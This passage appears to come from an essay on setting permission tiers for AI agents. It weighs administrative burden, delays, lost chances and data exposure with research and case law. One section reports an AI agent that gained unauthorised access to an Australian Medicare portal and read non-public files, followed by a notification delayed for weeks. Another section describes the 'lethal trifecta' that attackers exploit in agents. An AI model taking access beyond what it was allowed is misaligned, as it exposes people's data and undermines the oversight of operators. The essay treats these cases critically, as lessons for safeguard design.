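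A forecast must extend far enough ahead to include delayed effects. The planning agents in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds looked nine steps ahead, which was enough for those tests. If each step were a day, a nine-step forecast would miss rent due on the twentieth day. Krakovna and colleagues avoid a fixed cut-off by comparing the two futures at every later step, but they had a perfect simulator of a very small world.

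Operators have no simulator of a claimant's life, and their databases hold the payment, the address and perhaps a date of birth, but nothing about the claimant's landlord, overdraft or deadline for answering an employer. Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain realistic estimates of other people's prospects, although they suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing. Collecting these details about each claimant would also take away some of the privacy that a permission tier should protect. An operator can instead record how long people wait after a mistaken suspension, how many hours they spend getting it lifted and which bills they miss, and use those records when deciding about the next person.

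## Measuring the cost of delay and paperwork

For more than a decade, public administration researchers have studied the hours, waits and missed bills that an operator would need to record. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) supplied the field's main concept, which Herd and Moynihan developed in a 2018 book of the same name. A person faces an administrative burden when they experience dealing with an institution as onerous. The burden consists of learning costs, compliance costs and psychological costs.

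Suppose an agent at a benefits office confuses a claimant with someone who has the same name, concludes that she earns too much, and suspends her benefit. Her learning costs are the effort of noticing that the money hasn't come, finding out why, and working out what evidence would change the decision. Her compliance costs are the time and effort she then spends on the office's demands, such as collecting bank statements, getting a letter from her employer and waiting on the phone. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) describes psychological costs as people's emotional responses to dealing with the state. Hers might be worry about the rent and humiliation at having to prove her honesty to the office that made the mistake.

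Moynihan explained in an interview with Kalena Thomhave that red tape refers mainly to the rules themselves, while burden refers to how people experience them. Sludge, a term from behavioural economics, is friction that makes it needlessly hard for people to do what they want, such as cancel a subscription. An operator can count its rules and forms without learning how long people spend on them. A form that takes an accountant ten minutes may take someone with poor eyesight an afternoon.

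The theory grew out of people's dealings with governments, but the customer with the frozen bank account bore the same kinds of cost.

### Mistakes as a source of burden

Much of this research deals with people applying for something. Widlak and Peeters (2020), in *Administrative errors and the burden of correction and consequence*, instead studied people affected by a mistake, through the case of a Dutch woman whose troubles began when the police made an error in registering her stolen car. They distinguish the burden of getting an error corrected from the burden of living with its effects, such as losing access to a benefit. An operator can reduce the first without reducing the second. If a benefits office lets a claimant contest a suspension with one click but takes six weeks to answer, she can request a correction with little effort but still be unable to pay her rent while she waits.

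Shared databases make delay and paperwork worse. DutchNews' *Minor government errors have a major impact* (2014) reports an auditor's warning that the tax office, the student loan service and the water boards may all copy a wrong address from one another's files. One family, mistakenly registered as emigrants by officials, lost several benefits and fell into serious financial difficulty. The office that made such an error can restore its own record and consider the matter closed while the copies still cause harm elsewhere. The Netherlands now has a national desk that helps people get these errors corrected and tries to stop the resulting reminders and fines, according to West Maas en Waal's municipal guide *Reporting center for errors in government registrations*.

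Holler and Tarshish (2022), in *Administrative Burden in Citizen-State Encounters*, interviewed twenty Israelis who had claimed a disability allowance or income support. They traced the burdens of claiming to waiting, communication breakdowns and administrative errors, which tended to cause one another. One woman waited two years for back payments because a document was missing and nobody had told her. She found out only when a friend's sister-in-law, who worked at the agency, looked up her file. Another woman received too little in some months and nothing in others. The agency had at times recorded her as earning 20,000 shekels a month, which she never had, and although officials admitted the confusion, she had to go to the office to correct it. The agency's accounts would show a third woman's claim as paid in full, although she received the money in arrears, after ten months of requests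 for one more document.

All twenty eventually obtained their benefit, so the study leaves out anyone who gave up. Holler and Tarshish also recruited partly through Facebook groups and advocacy organisations, where people with grievances probably gather. Their interviews can't show how common such experiences are, but they show where an operator's records might go wrong. A complaints system measures delay from the day a complaint arrives, and by then the woman with the missing document had been waiting for most of two years.

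*That's where the hunt for the correction begins* (2024), which draws on 19 interviews with Israeli benefit recipients, identifies errors as a distinct source of learning costs. An agency can publish a guide to applying for a benefit but not to a mistake it doesn't know it has made, so the claimant has to identify the error and then find someone to tell. The interviews also point to lost trust in the system, a need for human contact, and one positive effect: people who have fought an error become better at dealing with bureaucracies.

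### Evidence on delay

*Does Delay Cause Decay* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2017) separates the effect of waiting from everything else in a claimant's life, which interviews can't do. It uses records of people who applied for Social Security Disability Insurance, the US programme for workers who become too disabled to work. Simply comparing long and short waits would be misleading, because applicants with the most severe impairments tend to get the fastest decisions and are also the least likely to work later.

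The study estimated the effect of waiting by comparing applicants whose examiners worked at different speeds. Within each office, chance largely determined which examiner got which case, once the type of impairment was taken into account. Cases took about three months on average, but an examiner at the 90th percentile of processing time averaged 1.9 months longer per case than one at the 10th. Slow examiners were no more or less likely to award benefits. Their applicants therefore differed from other applicants mainly in how long they had waited, so any later difference in employment is plausibly an effect of the wait.

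Among applicants who won benefits at the first decision, each extra month of waiting lowered the later employment rate by 0.39 percentage points, or 4 per cent, and annual earnings by $126, or 8.6 per cent. The effect on employment lasted at least six years after the application. Most of these people would not have worked anyway, so a few lost much more than the average. For every 250 people who waited an extra month, about one fewer had a job in a given year.

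Autor and colleagues checked this interpretation using the programme's waiting period. Nobody can draw the benefit until five months after the disability began. An earlier answer during that time gains the applicant nothing, so delay should do no harm, and they detected none. In the 2015 draft of *Does Delay Cause Decay*, about a quarter of successful applicants got their answer before the five months were up. The 2017 version puts the loss at 0.46 points a month for those who heard later.

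The whole process took 13.5 months on average across all applicants, including those whom examiners first turned down. Autor and colleagues estimate that this wait reduced employment by 4.2 percentage points, or 19 per cent, in the short run and by 1.6 percentage points in the long run.

This study is especially useful for permission tiers because the successful applicants got their money. The programme back-dated payments by up to 17 months, without interest, so a slow decision made little difference to the total value of their benefits. The delay had cost them almost nothing by the operator's accounts, but a large administrative dataset shows that fewer of them were working years later, a loss they did not recover.

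The size of the effect doesn't apply to every delay. Applicants who earned more than about $1,000 a month while waiting would lose their claim, so most stayed out of work, and Autor and colleagues suspect that their skills deteriorated. They also consider that applicants may have become less willing to work, or employers less willing to hire them because of the gap. A claimant whose benefit an agent suspends can usually go on working. A better comparison is a delivery platform whose agent suspends a courier's account, because the courier can't work there until someone lifts the suspension.

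### Evidence on paperwork

The cleanest evidence on paperwork comes from how San Francisco scheduled interviews for SNAP, the US food assistance programme once known as food stamps. Most households there that receive SNAP must renew their claim every year by filling in a form, proving their income and completing an interview, all by the last day of a given month. The interview doesn't decide whether they are eligible. To spread out its staff's work, the county gave each household an initial interview date during the month by matching case numbers, in order, to a list of free slots.

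Homonoff and Somerville (2020), in *Program Recertification Costs*, treated the interview dates as random and followed 39,360 renewals. Households with interviews at the end of the month were 10 percentage points less likely to renew than those with interviews at the start, a drop of 22 per cent. The date would have made no difference if everyone who failed to renew had become ineligible. Households with late dates attended the first interview at the same rate as everybody else, but those who missed it had only a few days to arrange another, while households with early dates had several weeks.

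Households that failed because of a late date lost an average of $558 in benefits over the following year (95 per cent confidence interval $169 to $948), but few lost close to that amount. About three quarters returned to the programme, most within weeks, and a household that returned quickly might have lost as little as $35. The other quarter stayed off for at least a year, which could cost a family of four up to $7,700.

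SNAP doesn't back-date payments to households that reapply, so even those that returned quickly permanently lost the benefits for the time they were off the program. Back pay would have made up most of that loss, but it wouldn't have helped the quarter who never came back, because it would reach only households that reapply.

An agent that assigned these interview slots would be doing the kind of task Singapore's guide uses as its example of an easily reversed action. Staff can move an appointment in seconds, and they did so for every household that asked in time, but only 6 per cent of households asked before their first interview date.

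### The defence of friction

Some of this friction is deliberate. Programmes require proof to deter false claims, and they require renewals to remove people whose circumstances have improved. Economists have also argued that a modest hassle directs help to those who need it most, because people with better uses for their time won't bother to apply. The counter-argument is that forms and deadlines take attention and understanding as well as time, and people in trouble may have less of both to spare.

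The research that Homonoff and Somerville review is mixed on whether application hassles mainly keep out people who need benefits less. When Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) gave people information about help with applying for SNAP, more of them enrolled, but the additional recipients tended to be healthier and to qualify for smaller payments, so the hassle had been keeping out people who needed the money less. Deshpande and Li (2019) found the reverse for disability benefits. After local offices closed, applications fell most among people with little education. Simpler notices about a tax credit for low earners raised take-up among the very poor.

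In San Francisco, households that lost benefits because of a late interview were about as needy as the average recipient, judging by the size of their benefits, so late interviews reduced spending without directing it to needier people. Many of these households were probably still eligible. Of all the households that failed to renew and stayed off the program for a year, 85 per cent had wages below the income limit and 58 per cent had no wages, although these figures omit income from self-employment and pensions.

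Households that dropped out and soon returned also created work for the office. Homonoff and Somerville cite an estimate from six other states that each such case costs administrators an extra $80. Homonoff suggested to the American Economic Association that agencies could pay benefits for one more month before cutting anyone off, or give every household thirty days after its interview date to finish the paperwork.

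None of this shows that an agency could safely stop asking for proof of income. Homonoff and Somerville studied the date of an interview that tested nothing, and they didn't measure fraud.

The case for friction is even weaker when the institution has made the mistake. Someone contesting a wrongful suspension has usually proved their entitlement once already, so hassle does little more to separate honest people from cheats. A demand helps separate them only if it is harder for a cheat to meet. The bank customer could produce a bill of sale for the car, while a thief would have to forge one. But either could wait in a phone queue, and a thief trying to take someone else's savings may well be more patient.

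### Automation and the work it moves

Agents might reduce burdens by making fewer mistakes than overworked staff, though an earlier wave of automation gives some reason for caution. *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens* (Young, Compton and colleagues, 2023) studied unemployment insurance in all fifty US states from 2002 to 2018. Federal rules require each state to reinvestigate a random sample of the claims it has paid and denied, so the error counts are unusually good. State agencies were wholly or partly responsible for a payment error in 7.34 per cent of the audited claims. These errors include overpayments and correct payments made for the wrong reason, so some cost claimants nothing.

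The researchers scored each state's rules for complexity, with points for provisions such as extra money for dependants or an alternative way of counting past wages. Where the rules were simple, error rates were much the same whether or not people filed electronically. Where they were complex, the error rate was about 2.5 times higher when electronic filing was common than when it wasn't. Over the whole sample, every additional hundred electronic claims went with about 1.9 more errors. (The article's text gives 4.5, but in its results table that figure belongs to claimants looking for a new occupation.)

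Young and colleagues measured how claims arrived, which is a loose proxy for automated decisions, and found an association but did not establish its cause. They suggest that the software may have misapplied complicated law, that states buying software may have cut experienced staff, or that the new systems may have added complexity. Earlier studies they cite found improvements, including fewer overpayments after states adopted standard data systems. Given the interaction with complexity, a low error rate in a simple programme is still poor evidence that an agent will do well in a complicated one, so the operator should measure each separately.

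Technology also shifts part of the clerk's job to the applicant or a relative, which saves the agency money whether or not the applicant finds filing easier. One woman whom Holler and Tarshish interviewed needed a whole day to reach the agency's office and was glad to file from home. But a man of 66 said he couldn't manage with a mobile phone, and a woman from an ultra-Orthodox community said many of her neighbours had no internet. Several interviewees complained that the agency's outsourced call centre lacked the authority to tell them anything useful. *The hidden costs of digital self-service* applies the theory of burden to what citizens lose when a website replaces in-person service.

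An AI assistant could reduce the claimant's work or add to it. If it told her within a minute that her suspension was based on another woman's wages, it would save her most of the effort of finding out what went wrong. If it could only recite the rules, it would be another obstacle to reaching an official who could lift the suspension. None of these studies tested such an assistant. A fair trial would compare claimants with and without the assistant on total hours spent, days without money and how often they gave up. Shorter calls wouldn't show that the assistant had helped, because a call also ends when the caller gives up.

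### Turning burden into an estimate

Governments already count some of this. ResponsiveGov's *Reducing Administrative Burdens* (2025) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security cut 21 million hours from the time that the public spends on its requirements. Hours are a good start, but they don't include days without money, out-of-pocket costs or the losses of people who give up. For a mistaken action, an operator can combine these in one formula:

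expected loss = (1 − *q*) × (*v* × *h*₁ + *c*₁) + *q* × (*v* × *h*₂ + *c*₂ + *B*)

Here *q* is the chance that the person gives up, *v* is the value of an hour, *h* is the hours spent and *c* is the money spent on fees, travel and borrowing. Subscript 1 refers to someone who persists until the operator corrects the mistake, and subscript 2 refers to someone who gives up. *B* is the money that a person who gives up never receives.

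Suppose the agent suspends the claimant's benefit of $400 a month. If she persists, the office restores it after 45 days and pays all the arrears. If she gives up, she goes without it for a year. The figures below are invented to show the method.

| | Persists | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Time, at $15 an hour | 9 hours: $135 | 3 hours: $45 |
| Copies and travel | $20 | $0 |
| Late fee on the rent | $35 | $35 |
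| Interest on a loan | $25 | $25 |
| Benefit never received | $0 | $4,800 |
| Total | $215 | $4,905 |

If one claimant in ten gives up, the expected loss is 0.9 × $215 + 0.1 × $4,905, or $684. Most of that loss comes from the claimant who gives up. At one in fifty, the expected loss falls to $309. At one in four, the share of San Francisco's late-interview dropouts who stayed away for a year, it rises to $1,388. An operator with limited time for research should therefore find out how many people give up before refining its estimate of how long they spend on the phone.

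An office that tracked only hours would report an improvement when more claimants gave up. If the share who give up rises from one in ten to one in four, the average time per claimant falls from 8.4 hours to 7.5, because people who give up stop early, but the expected loss doubles. The office's budget would also look better, because it keeps $4,800 for every claimant who gives up. Unless someone reviews the case, the office may count that money as a prevented overpayment.

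Operators often lack the figures they need. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *No response to hike in errors at employee insurance agency* (2025) found that errors had increased at the Dutch agency UWV and that their impact on recipients was unknown. UWV has begun checking 43,000 claims selected by risk, but it doesn't have the staff to look for every error in all 252,000 new claims from 2020 to 2024. Checking a random sample of a few hundred claims would give a rough estimate of how often the agency gets a claim wrong, and calling the people affected could establish how the mistakes affected them.

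The value of an hour is partly a moral choice. If the operator uses each person's own wage, a cleaner's wasted evening counts for less than a lawyer's, and a retired person's counts for nothing. Using one rate for everybody avoids this. The operator should also report the number of hours, so readers who disagree with the rate can substitute their own.

Days without money also need a separate line, because the formula includes the fee and interest from the 45 days but leaves out skipped meals and lost sleep. Discounted reachability would assign the delay a number, but someone would first have to choose the discount factor. Homonoff and Somerville cite interviews in which losing SNAP caused considerable stress even to people who soon got it back. They also cite studies in which recipients ate less towards the end of the month, when their benefits had run out. If a suspension also stops someone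 working, the operator should add lost future earnings, which the disability study suggests can continue for years after the suspension ends.

Even a complete estimate in dollars treats a $400 loss as the same for everyone. Economists often represent the value of money by the logarithm of what a person has to spend, so that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If two people without savings each miss a $400 payment this month, the one who normally lives on $1,000 a month loses ln(1,000) − ln(600), or 0.51, and the one who lives on $5,000 loses ln(5,000) − ln(4,600), or 0.08. By this measure, the payment matters about six times as much to the first person, although the operator owes both the same arrears. The logarithm is a convention, and it may understate the difference for someone choosing between rent and food.

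Time and health have a similar effect. A salaried employee can phone the benefits office from a desk, while an hourly worker loses pay or waits for a day off. Illness makes any wait harder. Holler and Tarshish describe this as a Catch-22, because the poverty or ill health that makes people need a benefit also makes them less able to fight for it. So *q*, the chance of giving up, is probably highest among the people for whom *B* matters most, and an average over all claimants will understate the harm.

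An operator can allow for this without prying into anyone's finances. A benefits office knows which of its payments go only to people on low incomes, and a bank can see the balance of the account its agent is about to freeze.

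## Lost opportunities and exposed personal data

The expected-loss formula includes hours, fees and missing payments, but not a job that went to someone else during the wait or a diagnosis that a stranger has read. Either loss can be complete before anyone notices the mistake, and correcting the record afterwards does little to reduce it.

### Chances that close

A person can lose an opportunity because a deadline passes or because someone else takes it. If an agent wrongly marks a grant application incomplete on the last day, the applicant misses the deadline. If it wrongly rejects a prospective tenant, the flat goes to the next person on the list. The loss then depends partly on whether the operator can provide a similar opportunity. In England, the law generally limits infant classes to 30 pupils per teacher, but a school can exceed the limit to admit a child who missed a place because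 of an admissions error. A landlord who had only one empty flat has no other to offer. A patient who loses a treatment slot usually gets another, but their illness may worsen while they wait.

Economists have a way to price a choice that can close. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. A developer can still build next year on land left wild this year, but can't turn a finished development back into wilderness. Waiting lets the decision-maker use whatever they learn in the meantime, and Arrow and Fisher showed that this has value even for someone who is indifferent to risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, found that people who replace an uncertain future with its average, and then decide as if it were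 certain, will choose the irreversible option too often. The value of keeping the choice open is a form of option value. (Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, because economists already used the shorter term for something else.)

Suppose an employer's agent screens applications for a technician's job and can't find one applicant's licence in the public register. There is a one-in-ten chance that she is licensed but registered under a former name. If so, she is one of five equally good candidates for a job worth $10,000 more to her than her next best option, so her chance of getting it is worth $2,000. Interviewing someone without a licence wastes $300 of staff time. Asking her for a copy of the licence and waiting two days costs $20.

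| Choice | If she is unlicensed (90%) | If she is licensed (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject now | $0 | $2,000 | $200 |
| Interview without checking | $300 | $0 | $270 |
| Hold the application and check | $20 | $20 | $20 |

If the employer considers only the first two choices, it should reject her. Holding the application is far cheaper than either and has an option value of $200, or $180 after paying for the check.

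Suppose the agent rejects her on Wednesday, the employer fills the job on Friday, and her licence arrives on Monday. The employer then apologises and reinstates her application, restoring its database to how it was on Tuesday. Her chance of getting the job has still fallen from one in five to zero.

These totals include everyone's costs. The applicant bears the entire $2,000, while the employer still has four good candidates and loses almost nothing by rejecting her. An employer that counts only its own costs would therefore skip even the $20 check.

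If the job is worth the same to all the candidates, the other four together gain the $2,000 she lost. Each now has a one-in-four chance instead of one in five, which is worth an extra $500, but those gains go to them and leave her no better off. The errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people, as they would if the register mostly loses track of women who changed their names when they married.

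The objection does help explain why full repair is difficult. The employer could give her this job only by taking it from someone who did nothing wrong. American courts are generally reluctant to order that in discrimination cases. They are more likely to order the employer to offer the applicant the next suitable vacancy, sometimes with pay until then.

Courts have sometimes awarded damages for a lost chance. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an English case, a theatre manager had offered twelve paid stage engagements to the winners of a newspaper beauty contest. One of the fifty finalists received her invitation to the last interview too late, and the engagements went to others. The manager argued that nobody could know whether she would have won, but the Court of Appeal upheld the jury's award of £100. The engagements paid an average of £4 a week for three years, or £624, so a twelve-in-fifty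 chance of winning one was worth about £150. Money can replace the average value of a chance, but it can't give the finalist the stage career she might have had.

### A rejected tenant in Massachusetts

*Louis v. SafeRent*, an American lawsuit over automated tenant screening, shows what a remedy can restore years later. In 2021 Mary Louis, a security guard in Massachusetts, applied for a flat. She had a good reference from her landlord of 17 years and a housing voucher that would cover part of the rent with public money. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the screening company SafeRent had given her a score of 324. The building's managers required 443, so they turned her down and offered no appeal.

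Louis and other applicants sued, arguing that the score disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and did not account for the vouchers. SafeRent denied wrongdoing and settled. In November 2024 a federal judge approved the settlement, under which the company agreed to pay about $2.3 million, including legal fees. Until late 2029, the settlement also bars SafeRent from giving landlords scores for applicants with vouchers unless an independent party has validated the scoring system.

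The settlement improved the prospects of future applicants and gave past ones some money, but it couldn't give Louis the flat. The Associated Press reported that she had found another, which cost $200 a month more and was in a less desirable area. If she paid that difference from the summer of 2021 until the judge approved the settlement, she paid about $8,000 extra. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the rejection was wrongful.

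SafeRent's program scored applicants, and the managers rejected Louis. An agent acting on such scores could send the same rejection without a manager seeing it. While the flat was still empty, someone with the authority to overrule the score could have read the landlord's reference and offered Louis the tenancy. A few weeks later, nobody could have done that without displacing another tenant.

### What deletion leaves behind

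Suppose an AI agent at a benefits office emails a claimant's medical report to her employer instead of her doctor. The employer agrees to delete it, but copies may remain on a manager's phone, in a backup, or in the inbox of a colleague the manager forwarded it to. Even if the employer deletes every copy, the manager still knows that the claimant has epilepsy. If the manager passes her over for promotion next year, she may never find out why.

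Fast deletion can also fail to protect the people whose data was exposed. In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom of information request with a spreadsheet that also contained the surnames, initials, ranks and workplaces of about 9,500 officers and staff. The file was off the public website within three hours. Six days after the release, the chief constable said that dissident republicans, whose groups have attacked police officers, had the information.

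A surname and a workplace are not especially sensitive for most people, and a similar list of a supermarket's employees would have caused much less alarm. The severity of an exposure therefore depends on who received the data as well as what it contains. A doctor who opens the wrong patient's file has a duty of confidentiality, but an abusive former partner who learns someone's new address may use it the same day.

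The harm also depends on whether copies persist. A clerk who glimpses a stranger's bank balance will probably soon forget it, but a spreadsheet on the internet can circulate for years. Finally, a person can make some exposed data useless to a thief by changing it, but other data stays accurate for life.

| Exposed data | Can the person change it? | What remains after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Yes, in minutes | Whatever someone did or read before the change |
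| Bank card number | Yes, the bank issues a new card | The time spent updating payments |
| Home address | Only by moving | The cost of the move, and the old address in other records |
| US Social Security number | Rarely, since officials replace it only in limited circumstances | Old records under the previous number |
| Diagnosis | No | The exposure itself |

An operator shouldn't average these features. Sending someone's address to a violent former partner is a severe exposure, even though only one person receives it and most people's addresses are easy to find. The affected person can change a password or move house only after learning of the exposure, so a delay in telling them can turn a minor exposure into a serious one.

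### Read-only actions

Tier schemes often put read-only actions at the bottom, as Younesi's does, because reading a record doesn't change the database. But reading can give information to someone who didn't have it, and the operator can't take it back.

The new recipient may be inside the operator's own organisation. Suppose a council's housing department has a file showing that a resident fled a violent husband. If an agent processing her parking permit reads the file and includes this in its summary, the parking clerk learns it, even though nobody changed a housing record and no data left the council.

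Reading a file may also disclose it to a vendor. When an agent runs on another company's model, the operator normally sends that company the text the agent reads, and the company may store it for some time. A contract can reduce the risk of misuse by restricting what the vendor does with the text and requiring its deletion, but the vendor has still received it. Even a web search can disclose data, because the query goes to the search company. If an agent looks up the side effects of a named patient's HIV medicine, it tells the search company about the patient's illness, although most schemes would class the search as a read.

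An agent that reads a customer's file in the morning may repeat a detail from it in an email to someone else that afternoon. A reviewer who approves the email will probably check the address and the general sense, but may not notice that one sentence came from another customer's file. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can exploit that combination to obtain the private data, although each permission may look reasonable by itself.

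Even so, a gate on every read would swamp reviewers, and it would discourage agents from checking a record before they change it.

An operator can largely avoid both problems by classifying each read according to what it returns and who will receive the result. Looking up a branch's opening hours and retrieving a psychiatric history may use the same tool, but they belong in different tiers. The agent often can't tell what a file contains until it has read it, and by then the vendor may have the text, so the operator has to label sensitive folders and fields in advance.

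### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which administers the portal, didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

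The agent accessed both public and non-public files. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the portal's contents as non-sensitive information, such as spending figures, and said that investigators didn't believe the agent had accessed personal information. OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The company's review found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's message and uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct who knew about the breach and when.

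| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
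| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it |

Officials condemned the breach but described its effects as small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated medical statistics and included no individual's medical data. In November, Albanese also called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and warned that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for both the unauthorised access and the company's response.

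The officials' rating seems right on the evidence they gave. The statistics identified nobody, and the information taken has since become public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). But the effects were small because of what the files contained. The same access to named patients' records would have been a serious exposure, even if the agent had changed nothing.

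An earlier release of Medicare records showed that removing names doesn't always make medical data safe. In 2016 Australia's health department published billing records for about a tenth of the population, with the identities disguised. Researchers at the University of Melbourne found a way to reverse part of the disguise, and the department withdrew the data but couldn't recall the copies people had downloaded. The researchers later showed that a few known facts, such as the years a woman gave birth, could be enough to find her in the records. The 2026 files held aggregates instead of individual histories, so the risk of identifying people from them is much less of a concern.

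OpenAI's email came nearly twelve weeks after the breach and about four weeks after its security team had documented what happened. The delay would have mattered more if the agent had taken personal data such as passwords or addresses, because the people affected couldn't have protected themselves during that time. Information Age reports that Australia plans to create a regulator able to penalise AI companies that don't notify the government rapidly of such incidents.

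### The dispute over exposure without misuse

Lawyers disagree about whether patients would have been harmed if the files had contained their records and nobody had ever used them.

The leading American case arose in 2011, when Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car and the dealer ran a credit check. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, reported that his name was a potential match for one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had compared only first and last names. The dealer refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it.

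Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only 1,853 of them could seek damages in federal court over the inaccurate alerts. TransUnion had sent those people's reports to outside businesses. There was no evidence that it had sent out the other 6,332 people's reports during the period at issue, and the majority compared their alerts to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. The majority summed up its rule as "No concrete harm, no standing." A risk of future harm can justify a court order to prevent it, but the majority held that it doesn't by itself entitle anyone to damages. In dissent, Justice Kagan thought it hardly speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell these.

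In *Privacy Harms* (2022), Citron and Solove argue that American courts recognise too few of the ways misuse of personal data hurts people. Their list includes financial and physical harm, damage to reputation, relationships and peace of mind, and loss of control over one's own information. Many of these harms are small for each person but large in total, so a court that considers them one person at a time may dismiss them all. In *Risk and Anxiety* (2018), they argued that a data breach can harm people before any fraud occurs. A thief may wait years to use the data, and meanwhile victims spend time and money protecting themselves. Some may put off applying for a mortgage or a job because they fear what a credit check will show.

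One argument for requiring proof of misuse is that most exposures may lead to none. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office examined 24 large breaches and found evidence of resulting identity theft in only four. That study is old, and the true number may have been higher because investigators often can't trace a fraud to the breach that made it possible. Another argument is that if everyone whose data was exposed could collect damages, a company might be ruined by an incident that most of its customers never noticed. The Supreme Court also held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that people can't create a right to sue by spending money to guard against a speculative threat.

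The two sides are closer than they appear. The 1,853 people in *Ramirez* each had to show only that a third party had received the false report, not that they had lost a loan or a car. The majority also named disclosure of private information among the intangible harms that courts have traditionally recognised. By that reasoning, the claimant whose medical report went to her employer has a strong argument that she was harmed when the employer received it. The case is harder when a file was open to strangers but nobody can show that any of them looked at it.

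European courts have gone further in such cases. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a well-founded fear of misuse after a breach can count as damage under data protection law. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a case about information that strangers had collected from Facebook. It held that losing control of one's data can itself count as damage, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation.

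An operator can set permission tiers without resolving this dispute. Courts consider after an exposure whether misuse followed, but when an agent is about to open or send a file, nobody knows yet whether it will. The operator has to decide based on risk, which even the majority in *Ramirez* accepted as a reason to stop a disclosure before it happens. The hours that people spend changing passwords and watching their accounts are also predictable, and the estimate of burden should include them even if nobody ever misuses the data.

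## When the law requires a check before the action

Judges face the same choice as tier designers when an agency wants to stop someone's payments before hearing objections. The court has to decide whether a later remedy would repair enough of the harm if the agency was wrong. The US Supreme Court reached opposite answers in a case about welfare and, six years later, a case about disability benefits.

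### Stopping welfare and stopping disability benefits

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged the way officials ended their welfare. An official who thought someone no longer qualified sent a letter explaining why, and the recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. The recipient could send a written statement but couldn't appear in person. If the reviewer agreed with the first official, the city stopped the payments at once. The recipient could then ask for a full hearing before an independent officer, and anyone who won received everything the city had withheld.

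The city could therefore reverse its own action completely, but the Court ruled 5–3 that a hearing had to come before the cut-off. An eligible recipient who lost welfare would lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". Having to find food each day would also make it harder to fight the decision. State rules required a full hearing within ten working days of a request and a decision within twelve more, but officials conceded that they didn't meet these deadlines.

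The earlier hearing could be informal, but the recipient had to be told the reasons and given a chance to speak in person and question hostile witnesses. The person deciding had to be someone who had not helped make the decision under review.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned George Eldridge, who received Social Security disability benefits for chronic anxiety and a back condition. A state agency concluded that he had recovered enough to work, and his benefits ended. The Court ruled 6–2 that he had no constitutional right to a hearing before the benefits stopped, partly because he would receive full back payment if he eventually won.

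New York's welfare recipients could get back payment too, so it can't alone explain the different results. The majority in *Mathews* accepted that Eldridge's potential injury was similar in nature to theirs but thought it would usually be smaller. Disability benefits go to insured workers whatever their means, so someone who loses them may have savings, a working spouse or other public aid. Disability decisions also depend mostly on doctors' reports, which an official can assess on paper, while welfare decisions often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth.

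The agency also warned Eldridge before it stopped his benefits. It sent him a questionnaire, told him its tentative conclusion and let him reply in writing. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back. *Mathews* therefore lets an agency stop payments before an oral hearing, but it is poor support for an AI agent that suspends a benefit before the claimant has heard anything.

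### The three factors applied to a suspension

American courts still use the three factors that the Court set out in *Mathews*:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of any additional safeguard;
3. the government's interest, including the expense and administrative work that the safeguard would involve.

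In the benefits office example, the agent confused a claimant with someone of the same name and suspended her $400 monthly benefit. The office is deciding whether the agent should send a notice and wait ten days before suspending anyone's benefit in future.

Her unrecovered loss belongs under the first factor, and the office can measure it with the expected-loss estimate, which already includes the chance that she gives up. The office would leave this loss out if it assumed that a mistaken suspension costs her nothing because it pays all arrears in the end.

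Under the second factor, a notice that named the employer would let her see immediately that the wages belonged to another woman. It would help less with an error in a calculation she couldn't check. But the value of catching a mistake depends on how much harm the mistake would have done. An office that counted that harm as zero under the first factor will therefore give the notice no value under the second, however many errors it would catch.

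The third factor covers the staff who read the replies and the ten extra days of benefit, about $133, for each person who really was ineligible. The office will recover little of that money, as the Court accepted in both cases. The claimant's loss doesn't belong here because the office has already counted it. (An operator that wants a definite threshold for a gate can put all three factors into dollars.)

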